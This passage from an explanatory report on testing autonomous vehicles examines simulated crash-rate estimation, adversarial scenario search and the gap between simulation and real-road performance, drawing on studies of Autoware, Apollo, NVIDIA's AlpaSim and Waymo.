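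The simulated drivers follow a standard formula for keeping their distance from the vehicle ahead. To produce mistakes, each also has a small probability of ignoring other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while. Liu and colleagues adjusted these probabilities to match five years of Michigan crash records. For the test itself, they multiplied the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 1 in 10 at intersections and 1 in 100 elsewhere.

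Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 330 miles. Human drivers in the Michigan records crashed 3.00 times per million miles, so Autoware's estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times as high.

That ratio is probably too high because the simulation counts every collision, including those with a speed difference below 5 mph, which crash records often omit. Autoware would still be about 70 times worse than the 100-Car volunteers, whose count also included minor contacts.

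The figure also leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect another vehicle, because Autoware received the exact positions of all of them. Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the software got stuck, although a car that stops for no reason in a roundabout is a hazard. The estimate is therefore best read as the rate of crashes caused by bad driving decisions on laps in which Autoware did not get stuck.

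Importance sampling was hardly necessary for a car that crashes this often. About 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have given the same figure to within 10 per cent, by the formula in O'Kelly and colleagues' paper. A car with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would need about 150 million miles to reach that precision, so importance sampling would be much more useful for the cars people now ride in.

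#### Failures that the traffic exposed

Liu and colleagues describe three faults that came to light during the laps, all of them in situations that drivers meet every day.

At a small roundabout, another vehicle edged slightly into the circle as it entered. Autoware planned a new path to keep clear of it and then froze. The freeze happened only when the two vehicles were in one particular position relative to each other, so a tester working from a list of scenarios would probably have missed it. The team reported the bug, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

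Autoware also did not slow down for aggressive drivers who were about to enter its path without the right of way. It reacted only once they were in front of it, which caused several crashes, especially at roundabouts. This fault had already appeared in the licence-style test, where Autoware failed 55 of the 74 cases in which another vehicle merges into a roundabout.

In the third case, Autoware was turning left on a green light and stopped in the middle of the junction, blocking the vehicles behind it. It had predicted that a car approaching from the side would drive straight through, even though that car had a red light. Autoware's prediction software ignores traffic lights, and its manual already listed this as a limitation.

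Of the three, only the frozen car at the roundabout was both new and hard to find any other way. Still, it is a good argument for continuous traffic, because the situation was ordinary and the failure depended on a detail nobody would have thought to specify.

### Programs that only look for crashes

Other researchers leave out the weights and train a program only to make the tested car crash. In *Learning to Collide*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained one to place a cyclist near a junction. The program chooses where the cyclist starts, which way they face and how close the car must be before they set off. Its score rises the closer the cyclist gets to the car, with a bonus for a collision and a penalty if the cyclist starts too close to the car's route.

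The program learned to put cyclists on the left of the junction when the car turned left and on the right when it turned right. Human drivers tend to overlook these places, so the results were plausible. But the tested car was a simple controller that followed a set path and probably made no attempt to avoid anybody. Each training session also settled on one kind of collision, though Ding and colleagues point out that a cyclist could come from either side of the route. A developer who fixed everything found in one session could still have missed collisions with cyclists coming from the other side.

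These searches cannot give a crash rate because the score does not measure how often a cyclist would really behave that way. O'Kelly and colleagues made this objection in 2018, when their own importance sampling produced only 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. Their program boxed in the tested car and made the vehicles behind it drive 20 per cent faster, but it kept track of the probabilities, so engineers could still rank the resulting dangers by likelihood. A pure search gives engineers a list of crashes without the probabilities they need to decide which to fix first.

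A program that isn't required to be realistic may also produce crashes that no driver could avoid. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, complain that many attacking vehicles ram the tested car from the side or cut in at impossibly short distances. Their program gets most of its score in a zone where the tested car can still avoid a crash if it reacts within 0.3 seconds and then brakes hard. They compared it with the Michigan method of 2021 and with programs scored on standard measures of danger, such as the time left before a collision. They ran each method 1,000 times against the same simulated car on a three-lane highway.

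| Method | Collisions | Tested car hit the other vehicle | Average gap at cut-in | Average time from cut-in to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan method | 192 | 116 | 5.7 m | 0.53 s |
| Scored on time to collision | 290 | 222 | 4.6 m | 0.49 s |
| AuthSim | 287 | 270 | 7.2 m | 0.75 s |

Yang and colleagues call a collision valid only if the tested car ran into the other vehicle. AuthSim is clearly the best by that standard, with 94 per cent of its collisions valid against 60 per cent for the Michigan method. The comparison is a little unfair to the Michigan method, which is meant to measure a crash rate and includes collisions where the tested car is hit from behind because they happen to real cars. Excluding all of these collisions would hide a car's habit of braking for no good reason.

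AuthSim's crashes are still extreme. On average, a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react has 0.45 seconds left to brake, and it would lose only about 4 mph in that time at the braking limit Yang and colleagues assumed. Most human drivers would not reach the brake pedal before impact. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often real drivers enter each zone, because the data would be expensive to collect. They assumed equal probabilities and then raised the probability of the zone they wanted to test, so AuthSim cannot give a crash rate either.

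*Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* (2025) adds a setting that controls how strongly the attacking vehicle tries to disturb the tested car. At low settings, the attacker changes speed smoothly and has little effect. This is useful for training a car on gradually harder cases, but a difficulty of 0.5 is not a probability and does not indicate how often the situation occurs in real traffic.

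Pure search is a reasonable choice early in development, when a car has many faults and any crash is informative. Once developers have fixed the easy faults, they need the probabilities to decide which of the remaining ones matter.

### The everyday behaviour underneath

The weights convert the crash rate in the altered traffic into a rate for ordinary traffic as the simulation defines it. If real drivers cut in once in 5,000 runs and the simulated ones do so once in 10,000, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be half the true one. More runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a vehicle that fails to yield as it enters a roundabout. Whether it hits a circling car depends on how far apart the two usually are, so if the simulated spacing is wrong, the simulation can underestimate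 crashes and make a self-driving car look safer than it is. The software faults that the simulation reveals may still be real, as O'Kelly and colleagues note, but its crash rate is unreliable.

The Michigan team built these methods for rare events, but the methods should be most trustworthy when a rare crash results from common behaviour. Recordings contain thousands of lane changes, so researchers can measure how drivers make them. Nobody has comparable data on tornadoes or escaped elephants, so a crash rate for such events would be based on a guess.

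For a routine danger, the tester also has to make the difficult versions of an encounter frequent, such as a fast walker who appears from behind a van 10 metres away. Suppose a pedestrian steps out every 240 miles and the car mishandles one encounter in 10,000. Simulating a pedestrian every quarter-mile cuts the miles needed by a factor of about 1,000, but it still takes about 10,000 encounters to see one failure. Making the difficult versions more frequent reduces that number, but the tester must know how often each version occurs on real streets.

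The traffic in both the 2021 study and the Autoware test consisted only of vehicles, so neither crash rate includes the child between parked cars. The simulated highway drivers may also leave more room than real ones when they change lanes. In 1,240 miles of ordinary simulated driving, no vehicle cut in less than a second and a half ahead of either tested car. At 67 mph that is a gap of 45 metres, and drivers on busy highways often cut in closer. Feng, Yan and colleagues checked their traffic against the recordings for speeds and following distances, but they report no such check for lane changes.

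The Autoware test raises a similar doubt. In 2021 the Michigan team found that standard driver formulas produced unnatural speeds and spacing, and concluded that researchers could not use them directly for this purpose. The simulated traffic in the 2025 Autoware test uses one of these formulas, with random inattention added. Its drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in the Michigan records, but Liu and colleagues had tuned the inattention to those records, so the match is not independent evidence that the traffic is realistic. They had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

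Better data may come from roadside sensors, such as those Mcity describes at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, which classify road users and record their speed and direction. These could show how often pedestrians cross against the light and how fast they walk, but probably not how often a child runs out from between parked cars halfway down a block.

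## How well simulation predicts the road

The third step of the argument relies on simulation for dangers that testers cannot stage. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman agrees that simulation can help, but only once somebody has shown that it predicts what happens on real roads. The simulation gap is the difference between how a car performs in simulation and on the road. If a car fails in simulation but would have coped on the road, the false alarm wastes engineers' time. If it passes in simulation and then fails on the road, the simulation has created false confidence, which can get people hurt.

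Researchers have worked on the gap for years but have seldom counted these errors. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of it. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or what software detected in it, and only eight reported how often a system passed its tests or disengaged. Better images may not change what the car does, while a tiny timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car only just stops in time.

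### The same test in simulation and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested one everyday situation both in simulation and on a real test site in California. A Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and walked on. A program ran 1,294 versions in a virtual copy of the site, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they waited. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which happened in about 2 per cent of versions. The team then staged seven of these versions on the real site with a dummy.

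| Result in simulation | Versions staged | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5 per cent of the runs of versions that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one collision, and 93.3 per cent of the runs of versions that were safe in simulation were also safe. A track run was about nine times as likely to be unsafe if the simulation had predicted it, so the simulation is a good way to choose which versions to stage. A pass in simulation is much weaker evidence, because one of the 15 track runs predicted to be safe was unsafe, and with so few runs the true rate of such errors could be as high as 28 per cent. In that run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation.

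Some of the difference came from the track equipment. The dummy's platform could not start automatically, so somebody started it by hand after a countdown. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the timings from the track. At the worst moment, the simulated and real paths were still 5 to 11 metres or seconds apart (the measure combines distance and time), while repeated simulations differed from one another by only 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight slope. The team concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

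That simulator and that version of Apollo are now old. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports a newer comparison, made with a small model car on indoor tracks. The researchers tested a single neural network that turned camera images into steering and speed, and a modular system with separate parts for finding obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and following it. They also tested mixed reality, in which virtual objects were added to the real car's sensor data. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

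| Software and layout | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

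The simulation missed all seven real failures and reported five that did not happen. Its results matched the real car's only where nothing went wrong, whereas mixed reality matched the number of failures every time. A model car and a simulator built on a game engine are very different from Waymo's equipment, and the camera network was trained only on real images, so it was bound to do worse on simulated ones. But with the same network, the simulation reported false failures in one layout and missed real ones in another, so a developer could not have corrected for these errors just by making the tests stricter.

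### Sensors

In the modular software, the failures at the bend came from sensing. When the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the car completed all eight runs both on the track and in simulation. The distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. A simulation that supplies exact positions, as the Michigan team's did when it tested Autoware, would have missed these failures.

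Newer simulators use images reconstructed from real recordings. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a recorded scene with Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. The same driving software drove one scenario three times on the road, three times in a standard simulator and three times in the reconstruction. It failed every run in the standard simulator and completed every run in the reconstruction, where it also stayed closer to the path it had taken on the road. This was a small test of one scenario, but it suggests that much of the sensor gap comes from crude graphics, which better software can fix.

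*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) isolates the effect of the images by giving a driving model real camera frames and simulated versions of the same frames. Its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop was the same on 99.0 per cent of frames. This is close agreement for ordinary driving, but a different decision on one frame in 100 could matter when the aim is to measure a failure probability of one in 10,000 encounters. The model will probably correct a difference that lasts a single frame, but if the decisions differ all the way to the crosswalk, the simulated car may stop where the real one would not.

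Waymo has pointed out that reconstructed images become unreliable away from the recorded path. According to *Argus* (2026), NVIDIA's AlpaSim therefore keeps the simulated car within 4 metres of that path on each side, about one lane's width.

### Vehicle motion and timing

Engineers can test how well a simulator reproduces a car's motion by sending the same commands to a real car and a simulated one. In the small-car experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that the simulated car's turning radius was 45 per cent too small on left turns but off by only 14 per cent on right turns. The real car steered unevenly, and the team had probably calibrated the simulator on right turns. The simulated car also stopped in about 12 per cent less distance than the real one.

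A 12 per cent error in braking distance can change the result of a test. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 25 mph at 0.8 g and stops in about 8 metres, half a metre short of a pedestrian. If the real car needs 9.1 metres, it hits the pedestrian at about 6 mph.

Simulators are harder to check at the limits of what a car can do because the test itself is dangerous. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) covers J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards and can roll over if the attempt fails. The real vehicle reached only 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation. The shape of the path carried over from simulation directly, but the speed of rotation carried over only after a correction for the car's speed. Comparing the real and simulated data also exposed a fault in how the simulator related sideways acceleration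 to body roll, which neither set would have revealed alone. Hard braking in a straight line is easier to check because a test track is enough, and most everyday emergencies require it.

The car's computer is another source of error. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, cites one engineer who pointed out that a neural network may behave differently after developers shrink it to fit a vehicle's computer. Waymo slows its simulated software to match its slowest runs on the road, which accounts for the delay but not for any change in the network's decisions.

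### Simulated pedestrians and drivers

Researchers use the free simulator CARLA more than any other, and it appears in 45 of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and Weissl's review. Its standard pedestrians follow simple rules. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026) adds five types of pedestrian with different habits, but reports that they still do not make eye contact with drivers, negotiate with one another or follow local customs about crossing. The simulation also only partly represents situations where somebody hesitates because a driver's intention is unclear. It is therefore a poor test of whether a car can read people's intentions.

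The choice of pedestrian model also changes how the tested car behaves. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) compares CARLA's rule-based pedestrian with COMMOTIONS, a model of human crossing decisions. Like real people, the COMMOTIONS pedestrian is more willing to cross when an approaching car is more seconds away. The tested car slowed more smoothly and braked abruptly less often with COMMOTIONS than with the rule-based pedestrian. The rule-based pedestrian probably made the car look worse than it was, but the paper warns that unrealistic pedestrians can also hide real risks.

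Better pedestrian models are appearing, but the problem is still open. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (September 2026) finds that existing crossing models fall short and proposes one in which the pedestrian acts on an uncertain estimate of the traffic. *HABIT* (2025) builds a benchmark from the recorded movements of real people. Recorded movement should make the walking look right, but a person's decision about when to walk is harder to reproduce.

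Simulated drivers vary just as much in realism. Schumann and colleagues' model closely matched people, whereas the Michigan team had to tune its simulated drivers to crash at the right rate. AlpaSim's 2026 challenge uses log replay, so the other road users do not react to the car being tested.

How much this part of the gap between simulation and the road matters depends on the situation. A simple model of a person's behaviour is close enough for a child who runs out without looking, but not for a pedestrian at the kerb who is waiting to see whether the car will stop.

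### Kangaroos and the choice of what to simulate

Koopman's other condition is that testers must know what to put into the simulation. He gives the example of a self-driving test car that met kangaroos in Australia. Its software estimated an animal's distance by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground, which is often wrong for a kangaroo. A billion simulated miles would not have revealed the problem unless somebody had put kangaroos in the simulator. In his view, a billion miles on real roads would test the car and also expose it to the strange events that occur over that distance. Simulated miles would only test the car, and driving around the same block a billion times would prove very little.

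This is a strong objection, but it does not show that the missing events must be rare. Kangaroos are common in much of Australia, and any local driver could have suggested including them. Koopman himself says that a simulator may lack many things that happen every day. But including kangaroos might not have been enough. If the engineers had given the software each kangaroo's exact position, the simulated car would have avoided the animal and the fault in the distance estimate would have stayed hidden. To reveal the fault, the simulation also had to show the animal in mid-hop and leave the software to judge the distance.

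Koopman, Kane and Black also warn about a problem with repeated testing that software testers call the pesticide paradox. If engineers fix faults until the car passes a set of simulations, the car is free only of the faults that those simulations can find. Other faults that depend on very slight differences may remain.

#### Training on simulated hard cases

The choice of scenarios also matters when developers use simulation for training. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 28,130 real samples from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, and 47,553 simulated samples from CARLA. Only 12 per cent of the real samples were from night-time and 11 per cent from turns. They raised these shares to 41 and 54 per cent in the simulated samples, which also included 13 kinds of dangerous event, such as jaywalking and sudden cut-ins.

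The model receives images from six cameras and plans a path for the next three seconds. Xiao and colleagues scored it on real nuScenes recordings by how far its path was from the human driver's. For comparison, they also trained it with simulated data that had the same mix of conditions as the real data. The table gives the average error in metres.

| Real test conditions | Real data only | With ordinary simulated data | With simulated hard cases |
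|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Turns | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| Rain | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Day | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Straight road | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Sun | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Training on simulated hard cases cut the error by 42 to 52 per cent in difficult conditions, and worked clearly better there than training on ordinary simulated data. Ordinary simulated data did slightly better on straight roads and in sunshine. At night, the share of planned paths that would have led to a collision fell from 2.71 to 1.56 per cent. When trained on all the simulated data and about a fifth of the real data, the model did as well as it had with all the real data alone.

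This is good evidence that simulated practice can carry over to real images, but it does not show that the model handles rare dangers better. Xiao and colleagues say the model improved in rare, high-risk situations, but the gains they measured were at night, in turns and in rain, which every driver encounters. For jaywalkers and the other dangerous events, they give only a few example scenes.

The benchmark is also open-loop, meaning the car never drives the planned path and other road users never respond to it. Open-loop scores can be misleading. When models also receive the car's own motion as input, Ego-MLP, a small network that uses no camera images, gets closer to the human path than UniAD, a well-known model that uses them. The figures in the table come from a version without that input, but they still measure similarity to a human driver, not safety.

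The gains also depended heavily on the model. Adding the same simulated data to VAD, an older driving model, reduced its error in the difficult conditions by at most about 1 per cent. RoboTron-Sim needed each sample labelled as real or simulated, and information about where each camera was mounted. Simulated hard cases therefore do not automatically help, because the model has to learn which differences between real and simulated data to ignore.

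### What the developers reply

NVIDIA has the most direct answer to Koopman's demand for proof. NVIDIA advertises that AlpaSim cuts the variance in key real-world measurements by up to 83 per cent. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, most of them from NVIDIA, explain how a simulator can do this without being accurate. They run some scenarios both on the road and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. The estimate of road performance is then

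average of (F − βG) over the paired runs + average of βG′ over the other simulated runs,

where F is the result on the road, G is the simulated result for the same scenario, G′ is the result of a simulation with no road counterpart, and β is a weight.

Suppose the car keeps an average of 2.6 seconds away from a collision on the road and 3.0 seconds in simulations of the same scenarios. In 10,000 further simulations, the average is 3.1 seconds. With β set to 1, the estimate is 2.6 − 3.0 + 3.1 = 2.7 seconds. The simulator overestimates the average by 0.4 seconds, and the calculation subtracts this error.

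What matters is how closely the simulated results rise and fall with the real ones. With n paired runs, k other simulated runs and a correlation of ρ between the two kinds of result, the best choice of β multiplies the variance by

1 − ρ²k/(k + n).

An 83 per cent reduction therefore needs a correlation of at least 0.91, and would cut the road testing needed for a given precision to about a sixth. If the simulator were useless, the correlation would be zero and the method would use the road results alone. The method meets Koopman's first condition well, because the paired runs measure how far to trust the simulator.

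The evidence that simulation predicts the road covers only ordinary performance, however. Luo and colleagues say in a footnote that measuring rare extremes is critical but not their focus. If a car mishandles one encounter in 10,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 paired runs will contain no failures, which makes it impossible to calculate how well simulated and real failures correlate.

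Another reply is to score a new simulator against one that developers already trust. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that, over 501 scenes, a simulator that generates its images ranked four kinds of driving model in the same order as one that reconstructs them from recordings. NVIDIA takes this as evidence that the generated version is a faithful substitute. But the reference was another NVIDIA simulator, and the company counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path. The result supports using either simulator to choose between driving models, but the comparison did not test whether either one predicts what happens on a road.

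Developers with fleets can also answer the kangaroo objection by taking scenarios from their own driving, as Mobileye and Waymo do. Once one car has encountered a kangaroo, they can test every later release on that encounter in simulation. This works best for common events, which the fleet is more likely to have encountered. A quarter of the events in Waymo's review were still missing from its scenario library.

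Waymo's low injury-crash rate is stronger evidence than any realism score because it comes from the road. But the rate reflects everything the company does, including track tests, safety drivers and remote assistance, so outsiders can't tell from it how much the simulations contributed. They also can't compare predicted collisions with actual ones, because Waymo has not published its test scores. Waymo's school-bus fix did not solve the problem, so whatever checks the company made beforehand did not predict the result on the road.

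All of these companies benefit if people trust simulation. Fremont and colleagues also had a possible conflict of interest, since some of them worked for LG, which made the simulator, but they published results that count against the simulator.

### What regulators and raters ask for

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, has guidelines for assessing automated driving that cover simulation. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, the guidelines recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any use of simulated results for situations beyond those they compared. This justification is important because the main reason for simulating a collision with a child is that the developer cannot test it on the road.

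Euro NCAP checks manufacturers' predictions on the track and also requires them to qualify the simulation model behind those predictions. Its procedure allows the model to assume perfect perception, meaning that the simulated car has the exact position of everything around it. In the small-car experiment, the modular software had no failures once its planner was given exact positions. Euro NCAP's randomly chosen track runs should catch a car that often fails to detect the dummy, because they use the real sensors. The assumption is riskier for the head-on and high-speed crossing collisions that Euro NCAP does not stage.

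Lambertenghi and colleagues want assessors to turn these general aims into measurable limits for each claim. They also ask researchers to publish full tables of agreement and disagreement between paired tests, listing cases near the pass mark separately from easy ones. Otherwise a developer could get a high agreement rate by including many tests that any car would pass. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, is developing a standard for exchanging information about simulation quality but had not released it by October 2026.

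An update to the car's software casts doubt on earlier comparisons between simulation and the road, just as it does on earlier road miles. A new version of the simulator casts doubt on those comparisons too. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest identifying which earlier results an update affects and measuring only those again, but researchers have yet to develop a reliable way to do this.

### Whether routine dangers are easier to check

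Routine dangers provide far more real data to compare with a simulation than rare ones do, because a large fleet meets some of them thousands of times a week. A developer can use these encounters to check each part of the simulation separately, including how fast people step into the road, how they appear in the sensor data at dusk and how much room the car leaves them. For a tornado, the only real footage to compare with the simulated images may be videos from other people's cameras.

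A common danger that the car seldom mishandles can produce as few real failures as a rare one that it mishandles half the time, so the failure rate for a common danger is not necessarily easier to confirm. Ordinary encounters show that the simulation is accurate for ordinary encounters, but the developer still has to assume that it is accurate for the few versions of the danger in which the car fails.

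Track tests can check that assumption for routine dangers, because testers know what to stage. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people and half a day to set up their equipment, and another half a day for about 25 runs. Suppose a developer took one kind of situation, randomly chose 300 versions that its car had passed in simulation, and staged them on a track. If the real car passed them all, false confidence for that kind of situation would be below 1 per cent. At the pace of Fremont and colleagues, the tests would take 12 working days.
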